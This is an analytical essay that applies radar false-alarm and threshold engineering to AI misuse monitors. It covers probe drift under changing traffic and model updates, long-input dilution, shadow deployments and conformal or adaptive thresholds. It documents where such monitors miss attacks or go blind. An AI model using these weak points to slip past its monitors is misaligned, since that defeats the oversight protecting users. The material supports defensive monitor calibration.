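The next table compares a clutter map that uses *w* = 1/8 with a detector that averages over 16 neighbouring cells. Both are designed for one false alarm in a million, and the target is the fluctuating aircraft at 20 dB.

| Situation | Neighbouring cells | Clutter map |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate just inside a fixed edge, where clutter becomes 100 times as strong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
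| Detection with a steady target, 100 times the background, in a neighbouring cell | 21% | 81% |
| False alarm rate on the first turn after the background rises tenfold everywhere | 1 in a million | 14% |
| Detection of an aircraft on its fifth turn in the same cell | 81% | 0.9% |

A clutter map works well where the background differs from place to place but changes little over time, and averaging over neighbouring cells works well in the opposite case. Billingsley's measurements suggest that a map is usually the better choice for ground echoes. Echoes from one cell vary as the wind moves leaves and branches, but their statistical properties are often more stable over time than from one cell to the next. A map also keeps thresholds low in the shadowed cells between strong echoes, where the radar may still be able to detect a small aircraft. Averaging over neighbours would raise the threshold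 across the whole area.

A clutter map with a 15-turn memory adapts far too slowly for moving rain. On the ASR-9, the edge of a storm moving at 30 knots crosses a range cell in less than two turns of the antenna. If the rain is ten times as strong as the clear-air background, about 14% of the cells it has just entered raise false alarms, compared with about 0.04% at such an edge with cell averaging.

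A radar can use both methods because its speed filters separate most rain from the ground. The Lincoln Laboratory airport processor that Cartledge and O'Donnell tested uses a map for stationary echoes and neighbouring cells for moving ones. The ASR-9 also has a clutter map, and Fry and Prendergast (1996), in *Review of Safeguarding of Radar Units at Airfields*, note that the radar reduces its sensitivity in mapped areas where roads are visible. Cars on those roads produce moving clutter at a fixed location, so speed doesn't completely separate rain from ground clutter.

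### When the surroundings change

A clutter map automatically adjusts its thresholds to a new building. But it can't restore the radar's coverage behind the building, and the higher thresholds may hide aircraft above it. Engineers therefore need to know when the surroundings have changed enough to require a new site assessment.

Under the FAA handbook, the original survey team takes at least nine overlapping photographs from antenna height and joins them into a panorama marked with angles. If the radar later develops a problem, engineers can compare the panorama with the current view and look for new buildings, new roads or taller trees.

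Planning rules can prevent some changes. Under the FAA's 2024 order, no structure within 2,500 feet of a terminal weather radar should block its beam, and no structure further out should block more than 0.25 degrees of it in height or width. At 15 kilometres, that allows a building to rise about 66 metres above the antenna. For most of the airfield radars it covered, the British rule that Fry and Prendergast reviewed set a height limit that rose by one metre for every 100 metres from the antenna, out to 4,600 metres, where it was 46 metres above the antenna.

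Wind turbines show why such rules aren't enough. A turbine 5 kilometres away would fall outside the British zone, but over flat ground an antenna 20 metres high has a line of sight to a 150-metre blade tip almost 70 kilometres away. When Fry and Prendergast wrote their review for the Civil Aviation Authority, England and Wales had 24 wind farms with 431 generators. There are now far more turbines, and they are much taller.

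A turbine's tower is ordinary stationary clutter, but its blade tips move at around 80 metres per second (about 155 knots), a normal speed for a light aircraft, so the speed filters let part of the blades' echo through. This echo is also irregular. It is strongest for the instant when a blade is at right angles to the beam, and the beam sweeps each cell only briefly on each rotation of the antenna, so the radar detects some of these flashes and misses others.

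If a radar sets its thresholds for moving echoes from neighbouring cells, a turbine can raise the threshold in cells its own echo doesn't reach and mask aircraft there. A wind farm can put several turbines among the cells used to set a single threshold.

A clutter map would confine the damage to the turbine's own cell but would handle the flashes badly. With *w* = 1/8, one flash sets the next threshold at 2.6 times the flash's strength, and the threshold then falls by an eighth on each turn. An equally strong flash raises a false alarm only if it comes at least nine turns later. Frequent flashes therefore keep the threshold high enough to prevent false alarms, but the high threshold also hides aircraft. After a single flash 1,000 times the background, an aircraft with a steady echo 100 times the background would stay hidden in that cell for more than two minutes. Adjusting *w* only trades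 false alarms for missed aircraft, because the map stores an average and the problem comes from the variation around it.

Fry and Prendergast recommended keeping the simple slope limits but adding criteria for each type of radar and measurements of how each effect changes that radar's performance. They also proposed a formal assessment leading to a site approval certificate. This is a sensible addition because the same turbine could be harmless to one radar and a serious problem for another with different filters and thresholds.

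### Testing with a known signal

Clutter measurements describe the background, but engineers need a separate test to check whether the radar can detect targets. For terminal weather radars, the FAA uses a moving target simulator, a small dish and electronics box mounted 2 to 20 kilometres from the radar. It returns an artificial weather echo of known strength and speed, so engineers can check the transmitter, the receiver and the quality of the data from the main beam. Planted test cases provide a similar check for AI monitors.

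The simulated echo corresponds to weather moving at 5 metres per second, so the clutter filters don't remove it as they would the echo of a motionless object. The order also limits ground clutter at the simulator's location to 35 dB above the simulated echo, which is about as much as the filters can reliably remove.

The test signal has a reflectivity of 50 dBz on the scale that weather radars use for echo strength, compared with about 10 dBz for a typical dry microburst and about 0 dBz for some gust fronts. Because the signal is about 10,000 times as strong as the microburst, a radar that had lost most of its sensitivity might still detect it. Engineers learn more by checking the strength the radar reports. If the reading falls from 50 dBz to 47, the radar has lost half its signal somewhere, even though the test target is still plainly visible. A simulator in a fixed position also can't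 reveal a new building that blocks the beam in another direction.

A flight check covers more of the airspace. An aircraft flies a planned route while engineers record its true position and count how often the radar detects it. If the true detection probability is 81%, the result from 100 looks will typically be within about 4 percentage points of that, so a drop to 65% would be easy to notice. The ASR-9 takes eight minutes to make 100 looks, but they sample at most 100 of its 245,760 cells of range and direction, for one aircraft on one day. Engineers therefore have to choose routes through the places where they expect trouble, such as the edge of the coverage or the air above a new wind farm.

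The false alarm rate is easier to measure for the whole radar than for a single filter output, because every cell without an aircraft contributes to the count. At a rate of one in a million, the ASR-9's 4 million filter outputs would produce 100 false alarms in 25 turns, or two minutes, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 10%. A single filter output would produce one false alarm every 56 days, so estimating its rate as accurately would take 15 years.

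## How far AI monitors' false alarm rates move with the traffic

A company that runs an AI monitor usually chooses the threshold using conversations it has already collected, then applies it to whatever its users send. Tests of Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe give an unusually clear view of how the false alarm rate varies with the traffic, because the developers fixed the thresholds once and then counted false alarms on several kinds of harmless traffic.

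### One probe on three kinds of traffic

The probe reads the activations of Reflection AI's Beam model at one layer. For each token, it reduces 5,120 numbers to 64 and passes them to a small recurrent network. The network keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters. It was trained on about a million passages from agent sessions, each labelled harmful or harmless by a language model.

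Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data in two steps:

1. They chose one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's own output, because harmless passages of the two kinds receive different scores. Each threshold flagged 1% (or 5%) of the harmless passages of its kind.
2. They moved both thresholds by the same amount until at most 1% (or 5%) of 3,846 wholly harmless sessions contained a flagged passage.

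At the 1% setting, 38 of those sessions still raised a flag. The thresholds then stayed fixed for every later test.

| Harmless traffic | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3,454 held-out sessions from the same sources | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| 3,217 ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| 750 questions about cybersecurity | 2.00% | 5.73% |

The held-out sessions came from the same sources as the validation sessions, in about the same proportions, and on them both thresholds matched their intended false alarm rates to within sampling error, including the one that gave 5.44% instead of 5%. The coding sessions came from an outside collection of real users' work with coding agents, and the security questions came from a benchmark that tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

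The probe flagged security questions ten times as often as coding sessions at the 5% setting, and 21 times as often at the 1% setting. A stricter threshold lies further out in the tail, where a difference between two backgrounds has more effect, as it does in radar. The stricter setting flagged only 3 coding sessions and 15 security questions, but sampling error can't account for a gap that wide. The gap is also surprising because a security question is one short text, while a coding session can give the probe a million tokens to score.

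The 5.44% is itself an average over different backgrounds. The probe flagged 2.48% of the harmless sessions that Reflection AI had synthesized and 6.93% of those from deployment. It flagged 9.64% and 19.30% of the harmless sessions from two outside suppliers, although the last figure rests on only about 57 sessions. If the developers had set the threshold to flag 5% of harmless synthetic sessions alone, it would have been lower and would have flagged more than 6.93% of the harmless deployment sessions.

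A false alarm rate below the labelled rate means that the threshold is higher than the traffic requires, so the monitor misses more targets than it needs to. On the held-out sessions, moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting raised the share of harmful sessions caught from 80.2% to 94.1%.

Suppose a coding service is willing to interrupt 1% of its harmless sessions. It would naturally choose the 1% setting, which would interrupt only 0.09% of them and, if its harmful sessions resembled those in the test, miss about 20% of the misuse. Under the same assumption, the 5% setting would miss about 6%, and it would still be within the limit, interrupting 0.56% of harmless sessions. A service for security professionals with the same limit would also choose the 1% setting, but it would interrupt about twice as many harmless requests as it intended. Neither service could work out its actual false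 alarm rate from the validation figures.

Detectors other than probes have this problem too. Alfano and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, as a monitor that reads the text. At its own 5% setting, it flagged 2.93% of the security questions and one of the 3,217 coding sessions.

### Larger misses

Reflection AI's validation data already included sessions from deployment. When thresholds are set on curated data, false alarm rates can end up much further from their target. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 from a curated collection of instructions, and then tested the detector on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations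 with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in one collection from real users, depending on which of four language models it was applied to. Estimating a threshold from 200 prompts typically puts the false alarm rate off by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, so nearly all of this error came from the change of traffic.

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead of curated data, they controlled false alarms better, but the detectors missed a large share of the jailbreaks in some families. The curated-data thresholds had caught those attacks partly because they were too low for real traffic.

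*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a threshold that had flagged none of 192 harmless replies during calibration. When the tasks used new templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.81% of one model's replies and 35.94% of another's. Zero flags in 192 replies is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so bad luck in calibration is not a plausible explanation here either.

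When the traffic changes, it is hard to predict whether a detector will raise more false alarms or miss more attacks. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors of hijacked agents on kinds of work left out of the training data. With its threshold fixed, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% in medical tasks, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web. The same detector caught only 34.5% of attacks in banking and 62.0% in email.

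A model update can also shift the background, even if the users stay the same, because a probe reads the activations of a particular model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then ran the same probes on updated versions of public models, across 16 updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

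None of those failures changed the probe's AUROC by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the prompts keep the same ranking, so AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless prompts exceed the fixed threshold. A company that checks only AUROC after an update would conclude that its probe still works.

### From short inputs to long ones

Kramár and colleagues dealt with a different shift, in prompt length. Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, but training a probe on inputs that long is expensive, so they wanted probes trained on short prompts to work on long ones. They tested this by placing harmful requests at the start, near the end or at the very end of large collections of code. The harmless long prompts contained ordinary coding requests instead and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

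| Probe design | Short coding traffic: false alarms | Short attacks: missed | Long coding traffic: false alarms | Long attacks: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 11.37% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Redesign, highest average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
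| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The designs look similar on short inputs, but on long ones the existing designs fail in opposite directions. A 100-token request makes up about one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so a plain average reflects almost entirely the surrounding code. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, but the other tokens still dilute the request. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, although in their own results the attention probe they tested raised none and missed most of the attacks.

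Taking the highest moving average instead of the overall average keeps the harmful request visible. It also gives harmless code hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high value, and the false alarm rate rises from about 1% to 13.55%.

The redesign takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score. A harmful request can fill one of these windows, so the rest of the prompt no longer dilutes it, and the averaging tends to dampen isolated spikes. This dampening seems to matter, because one alternative that took maxima over single tokens flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long inputs worked slightly better than the redesign, but the training cost 22 times as much.

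These error rates are more informative than most because Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose the threshold on one kind of data and tested it on another. Their validation set contained no long inputs, and none of its ordinary traffic involved coding, whereas all the ordinary traffic in the test set did. The reported errors therefore include the effect of applying a threshold to unfamiliar traffic. If both sets had come from one pool, the result would have been more like Reflection AI's 5.44%, which shows that the threshold-setting procedure works but is little help in predicting the error rate on the next customer's traffic.

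Here too, security questions raised false alarms about ten times as often as ordinary requests. The redesigned probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.71% of harmless short prompts about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues accepted this deliberately. When they chose the threshold, they weighted errors on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as errors on harmless security questions, because ordinary requests are much more common. That choice depends on the mix of traffic staying the same. If security questions grew from 1% to 20% of the traffic, the overall false alarm rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.9%, even if the rate for each kind of request didn't change.

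### Fourteen months of malware

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a malware classifier on the first three months of a public collection of dated Windows programs. He set the threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless programs and kept it fixed while testing the classifier on each of the next eleven months. The table gives the results for six of those months.

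| Month | AUROC | False alarm rate | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 0.05% | 97.8% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.35% | 98.5% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 0.62% | 98.6% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 0.05% | 97.6% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.06% | 96.2% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 0.10% | 96.2% |

In February the threshold produced six times as many false alarms as it should have, while AUROC hardly moved. AUROC averages over all harmless files, and only 0.62% of them passed the threshold that month. Even if all of those had scored higher than every malware file, AUROC would have dropped by just 0.0062. The analyst sees a much larger change. If one new program in 1,000 were malicious, about half the alarms would be real at the intended false alarm rate, compared with 14% at February's rate.

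By May the false alarm rate was back to half its design value. The threshold had not degraded gradually, and a check in either November or May would have found nothing wrong. Detection declined more steadily, partly because malware families the classifier had never seen grew from 1.3% of the month's samples to 18% by July.

Monthly retraining eventually helped. The retrained classifier still had a false alarm rate of 0.34% in January. In February the rate fell to 0.03%, well below the target, but the classifier detected 95.9% of malware, compared with 98.6% for the old one. By September it detected 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for the old one.

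A change in where software comes from can raise the false alarm rate more than months of elapsed time. Canale tested another classifier, which reads a program's raw bytes, on harmless programs built with tools that he had kept out of its training. It flagged 29.9% of them, compared with 0.09% of those built with familiar tools. It had apparently learned to recognise the tools as well as the malware. An organisation could encounter such a shift in an afternoon by installing a new suite of software.

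### More traffic and the same number of analysts

More traffic brings more false alarms even at a constant false alarm rate, so security teams often work to an alert budget, a fixed number of false alarms they can review each day. Canale ranks a detector's alerts from highest score to lowest and reports the share of attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day.

This measure can reverse the impression that recall alone gives. In his simulated company of 200 people, whose systems produce about 415,000 log entries a day, simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of attacks. They also raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and when limited to ten a day they found no attacks.

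Canale then multiplied the people and traffic by ten. One of his better systems sends a few severe events straight to analysts and combines weaker evidence into a risk score for each person, device or service. Limited to ten false alarms a day, it found 62% of attacks in the original company and 32% in the larger one. To stay within that limit in the larger company, the system must raise its threshold until one-tenth the share of background activity triggers an alarm, and the weaker attacks then fall below it.

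How many detections are lost by lowering the false alarm rate depends on the tail of the background. With exponential radar noise, going from ten false alarms in 415,000 readings to ten in 4.15 million requires raising the threshold from 10.6 to 12.9 times the mean. The chance of detecting a fluctuating aircraft 20 dB above the background falls only from 90% to 88%. A loss of half the attacks suggests that harmless activity in the simulated company has a much heavier tail, or that many attacks score only slightly above harmless activity.

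The result comes from one system in a simulation with three random starting points, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to a real company. It also assumes that a company that grows tenfold hires no more analysts. If review capacity grew in proportion to traffic, the threshold could stay the same. But requests to an AI model can grow tenfold much faster than a review team can.

Individual companies can also exceed the false alarm budget when the average is within it. Canale fixed thresholds on three simulated companies and applied them to seven more from the same simulator. His stronger systems averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false alarms a day, but with each one, two to four of the seven companies exceeded ten.

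Another way to stay within a budget is to leave the threshold unchanged and have a language model dismiss false alarms before analysts see them. In Canale's tests, such models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had found. A safer arrangement sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model dismiss others only when it was very confident. This cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day in three simulated companies without losing an attack, but it lost 4 of 128 attacks in three new ones.

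### Running a monitor without acting on it

The closest AI equivalent of a radar site assessment is a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores live traffic and records what it would have flagged, while users receive their answers as usual. This lets the operator measure the alarm rate on its own traffic before false alarms affect any users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the refusal rate Anthropic measured by running the system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first-stage probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. Using the two combined scores, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so it flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

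The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries flagged, including harmful ones, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic. The earlier precision of 15% assumed that 1 query in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor catches 90% of harmful queries. Under the same assumptions, true alarms would make up 0.009% of queries and false alarms 0.041%, which raises precision to 18%. To measure the false alarm rate itself, reviewers would have to judge which flagged queries were harmless.

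Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, but in production the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. These errors are small compared with those Tehabsim and colleagues found with curated prompts, perhaps because WildChat is much closer to what Claude's users send. The new system's rate of 0.05% is well below the 0.38% Anthropic published for an earlier generation, but slightly above the 0.038% of the second system above. Its larger advantages were lower running cost and greater resistance to attack.

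A trial also shows what share of traffic the first-stage probe escalates to the second classifier, which accounts for nearly all the cost of running such a cascade. If a wave of harmless chemistry questions doubled that share, monitoring would cost nearly twice as much, even if refusals didn't increase.

The trial has to be long enough for rare alarms to accumulate. At an alarm rate of 0.05%, an operator needs 200,000 queries to collect 100 flags, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. To measure the rate equally well for a group of users who send 1% of the traffic, the operator would need 20 million queries in all. Anthropic can collect that many, but a hospital or a small software company using its own monitor may not. Smaller operators may have to settle for a rougher estimate for the few groups most likely to trigger false alarms, such as security staff.

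Missed attacks are even harder to find this way. In the example above, the system misses one harmful query for every 100,000 queries it receives, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged queries to find one. Cunningham and colleagues measured missed attacks separately, by paying people to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness. A silent trial also cannot show what users will do once the monitor starts refusing them, because users have no reason to rephrase requests that have been answered.

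Tools that support a monitor also need to be tested on local traffic. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that an alarm meant to detect changes in traffic raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed production traffic unless he recalibrated it on representative data. The tests also need repeating. A trial of Canale's malware classifier in November 2019 would have found a false alarm rate of 0.05%, half the design value, three months before the rate reached 0.62%.

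## Thresholds that follow the data in AI and anomaly detection

Cell averaging can set a radar threshold from 16 measurements because engineers know roughly what distribution the clutter follows. Nobody has a comparable formula for the distribution of scores that an AI monitor gives to harmless conversations, but statisticians have developed methods that don't need one. Some set the threshold once from a collection of harmless cases, and others keep adjusting it as new cases arrive, as a CFAR detector does.

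### Ranking a new score among reference scores

The simplest method compares a new case with *n* reference cases that the operator knows to be harmless. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define the conformal p-value of the new case as

*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if *p* is at most *α*, the false alarm rate the operator will accept. With 999 reference cases and an *α* of 1%, a new case raises an alarm if no more than nine reference scores equal or exceed its own, so the threshold is the tenth-highest reference score.

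To see why this works, suppose the new case is harmless and comes from the same background as the *n* reference cases. The *n* + 1 cases are then exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case is therefore equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when we rank all the scores. It raises an alarm only if it lands in the top *α*(*n* + 1) places, rounded down, so the chance of a false alarm is at most *α*, and ties can only lower it.

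The argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores or on how good the detector is. A useless detector has the same false alarm rate but catches few targets. However, the reference cases must be separate from the cases used to train the detector, because a model usually scores its training data as less unusual than new data.

*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) proposes charting conformal p-values in factories, with a single alarm line at *α*. A traditional control chart sets its limits three standard deviations on either side of the mean, which gives 0.27% false alarms if the measurements are normally distributed. The rate rises to 1.8% if they follow an exponential distribution. A conformal chart with *α* set to 0.27% stays within that rate for both distributions, but it needs at least 370 reference measurements.

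Conformal thresholds are closely related to ordered-statistic CFAR, which takes the *k*-th smallest of *N* reference values and multiplies it by a constant *T*. If *T* is 1, each numerator in the formula for its false alarm rate cancels the next denominator, leaving

*f* = (*N* − *k* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

This is exactly the conformal rate. With 16 reference cells, the lowest false-alarm rate a conformal threshold can reach is 1 in 17. Radar reaches one in a million by using a multiplier to extrapolate far beyond the highest measured value, and it calculates that multiplier by assuming an exponential distribution. Without that assumption, a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 reference scores, because the smallest possible p-value with *n* reference scores is 1/(*n* + 1).

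Cell averaging's assumption failed in the spiky clutter described earlier, and it produced about 5,000 times as many false alarms as intended. A conformal threshold with enough reference data from the same clutter would have kept to the intended rate.

### How many harmless cases a stated rate needs

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets an operator might have collected. But the operator collects one set and may use the resulting threshold for months. With 999 reference cases and a target of 1%, the true false alarm rate is typically about 0.3 percentage points from the target, and it exceeds the target for about 46% of reference sets.

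Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many harmless cases an operator needs to be 95% confident of staying within the target. The safest threshold that the data can supply is the highest reference score. Its true false alarm rate exceeds *α* only if all *n* reference scores happened to fall in the lower 1 − *α* of the background, and the chance of that is (1 − *α*)^*n*. Requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives

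*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *α*)

| False alarm rate the operator wants to stay within | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

The number of harmless examples needed to support a claimed false-alarm rate with 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the rate. Deng's study of visual inspection in factories had 150 harmless images for setting each threshold, which can support a claim no lower than 1.98%. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores gives only 78% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

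Deng therefore aimed for a false alarm rate of 10%, for which the ninth-highest of 150 scores is a high enough threshold. On one collection of images, three detectors had average false alarm rates between 4.8% and 6.8%. On another collection, Deng split the harmless images in three ways and got rates of 12.3%, 4.8% and 5.2% from the same detector. A 95% guarantee allows an occasional miss, so the 12.3% is consistent with the theory. Still, a factory that had used that split would have had more false alarms than it planned.

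Collecting only the minimum number of harmless cases also means missing more targets. With 299 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, and its false alarm rate averages 0.33%, a third of what the operator would accept. With 3,000 cases, the operator can lower the threshold to the 21st-highest score, which catches more targets and has an average false alarm rate of 0.7%.

These counts assume that the cases are independent. Deng warns that images from the same production batch may not be. The same applies to conversations from the same user, so 300 sessions from five users provide little information about a sixth user.

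An operator who cares more about precision can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a batch of p-values. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kα*/*m*, and flags the cases with the *k* smallest p-values. The value *α* limits the expected share of alarms that are false. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues with 1,000 reference cases and *α* set to 20%, 18% of alarms were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. Detecting rare targets requires far more reference data. To find 100 harmful requests in a million, with up to half the alarms false, p-values must be able to go as low as about 5 in 100,000, which requires about 20,000 harmless reference cases.

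These sample sizes protect against an unlucky draw from the right background, but they don't help when the background is wrong. Alfano and colleagues had enough harmless sessions to support a claim of a 0.1% false-alarm rate, but their probe still flagged security questions twice as often as intended.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold respond to its own mistakes. They designed the method for forecasts that give a range of values, where an error means that the true value fell outside the range. For a detector, the equivalent error is a false alarm. The detector compares each p-value with a working level, *α*_now, and updates that level after every harmless case:

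*α*_next = *α*_now + *γ*(*α* − error)

The error is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The step size *γ* controls how fast the working level moves. With a target *α* of 1%, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.99*γ*, which makes the detector stricter about raising alarms. A harmless case that raises no alarm increases the level by 0.01*γ*. The two movements balance when one harmless case in 100 raises an alarm.

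This keeps the long-run false alarm rate on target whatever the data do. If the working level falls below 0, the detector raises no alarms at all, so there are no errors and the level rises. If it goes above 1, every case raises an alarm and the level falls. Each step is smaller than *γ*, so the level always stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. After *T* harmless cases, the level has moved from its starting value *α*₁ by *γ* times the difference between *αT* and the number of false alarms. Since that movement is limited, so is the difference:

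|false alarms/*T* − *α*| ≤ (max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *γ*)/(*γT*)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The proof requires no assumptions about where the cases come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

The limit on excess false alarms is much tighter than the formula gives, because the working level usually starts close to 0 and can't fall far below it. The number of false alarms can't exceed *αT* by more than (*α*₁ + *γ*)/*γ*. With a target and starting level of 1% and a step size of 0.002, the excess is at most six, however long the detector runs.

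Suppose that harmless scores follow an exponential distribution and their mean suddenly doubles. The threshold that 1% of harmless scores used to exceed is now exceeded by 10% of them. In this example, the false alarm rate after the shift is always the square root of the working level. The table shows how the detector updates with a step size of 0.002, assuming that false alarms arrive at their average spacing.

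| Harmless cases since the shift | Working level | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.82% | 9.1% |
| 21 | 0.64% | 8.0% |
| 33 | 0.47% | 6.8% |
| 48 | 0.30% | 5.4% |
| 66 | 0.13% | 3.6% |
| 94 | −0.01% | 0% |

An adaptive conformal detector can respond to a shift only after it makes errors. In this example, six false alarms slightly overcorrect the threshold. Cell averaging would have needed none, because the levels in the neighbouring cells would have doubled at the same time.

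Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move, with a target error rate of 10%. During the 2008 financial crisis, the non-adaptive method's forecast ranges missed far too often for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive method's error rates, averaged over two years, varied no more than chance would explain. The paper's main comparison shows four shares picked because the non-adaptive method had failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight tested.

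### A correct average from wrong thresholds

At the end of the table, the working level is below zero, so the detector ignores everything, including real targets, until six more harmless cases have passed. This keeps happening because each false alarm lowers the working level by about 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the correct level of 0.01% in the new background. The detector therefore alternates between raising no alarms and raising too many. Its long-run false alarm rate is exactly 1%, but it ignores more than half of all cases.

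In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) credit this criticism to Bastani and colleagues. In the extreme, a detector could meet the long-run guarantee without using the scores, by flagging every hundredth case.

A smaller step size makes the swings smaller but slows the response. With a step of 0.00005 in the same example, the false alarm rate would take about 4,000 harmless cases to fall to 2%, and about 230 of those cases would raise false alarms. Choosing the weight in a radar's clutter map involves the same tradeoff between steadiness and speed. The best step size depends on how fast the background is changing, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

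The 2023 paper's answer is to choose the step size automatically:

1. Run several copies of the update side by side, each with a different step size.
2. After each case, measure how far each copy's working level was from the level that would have been just right for that case, and reduce the weight of copies that did badly.
3. Share a small part of the total weight equally among all copies, so that each can recover quickly if conditions change.
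4. Choose the next working level from one of the copies at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

These weights favor recent cases, so a copy with a large step can gain most of the weight soon after an abrupt shift. Gibbs and Candès prove an upper bound on the losses over every stretch of a given length, which rules out the worst kinds of cancellation. The bound is looser where the background changes faster. In their tests on share prices and COVID-19 case counts, the working level did not show the harmful oscillation.

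*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a strict long-run guarantee can worsen a detector's performance even when the background is stable. An ideal threshold with a false alarm rate of exactly 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms over a million harmless cases, give or take 100 by chance, and this random variation grows with the square root of the number of cases. A guarantee that allows variation of that size has little effect on performance. Under a stricter guarantee, the detector must sometimes depart from the ideal threshold just to bring the count back into line.

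The paper counts how often a method disagrees with an ideal detector over *T* cases. Suppose the method must keep its error count within a constant times *T*^(1 − *β*) of the target, so that a larger *β* is stricter. The lowest achievable number of disagreements then grows as √*T* for *β* up to 1/2, and as *T*^*β* above that. The original update, with its constant step, corresponds to *β* = 1, and its threshold moves after every case without ever settling.

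Shrinking the steps over time reduces the loss, but at *β* = 1/2 it still grows as *T*^0.75. Ignoring constant factors, the loss over a million cases is about 32,000 decisions, compared with 1,000 for the best method. Gui and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations of 250,000 steps, even though they started the adaptive method at the correct threshold.

The better method sets an ordinary conformal threshold from all past scores and overrides it only when the next case could break the guarantee. If one more false alarm would exceed the upper limit, the detector lets the next case through regardless of its score. If one more quiet case would take the false-alarm count below the lower limit, the detector raises an alarm regardless of the score. No monitor operator would want or need this second override. The result also covers unequal limits, where the looser limit determines how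 much performance is lost, so setting only an upper limit on false alarms sacrifices little performance on stable traffic.

If the background changes so that 10% of harmless cases cross the threshold, a detector that has already reached its cap can hold the average at 1% only by letting about nine in ten cases through unchecked. A threshold based on all past scores would take a long time to correct this. The paper leaves open how to follow a drifting background while keeping this kind of guarantee.

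### Finding out which alarms were false

These methods suit share prices because the next day's price shows whether the forecast was wrong. In an AI monitor, the update depends on whether each harmless case raised an alarm, but no labels show which cases were harmless.

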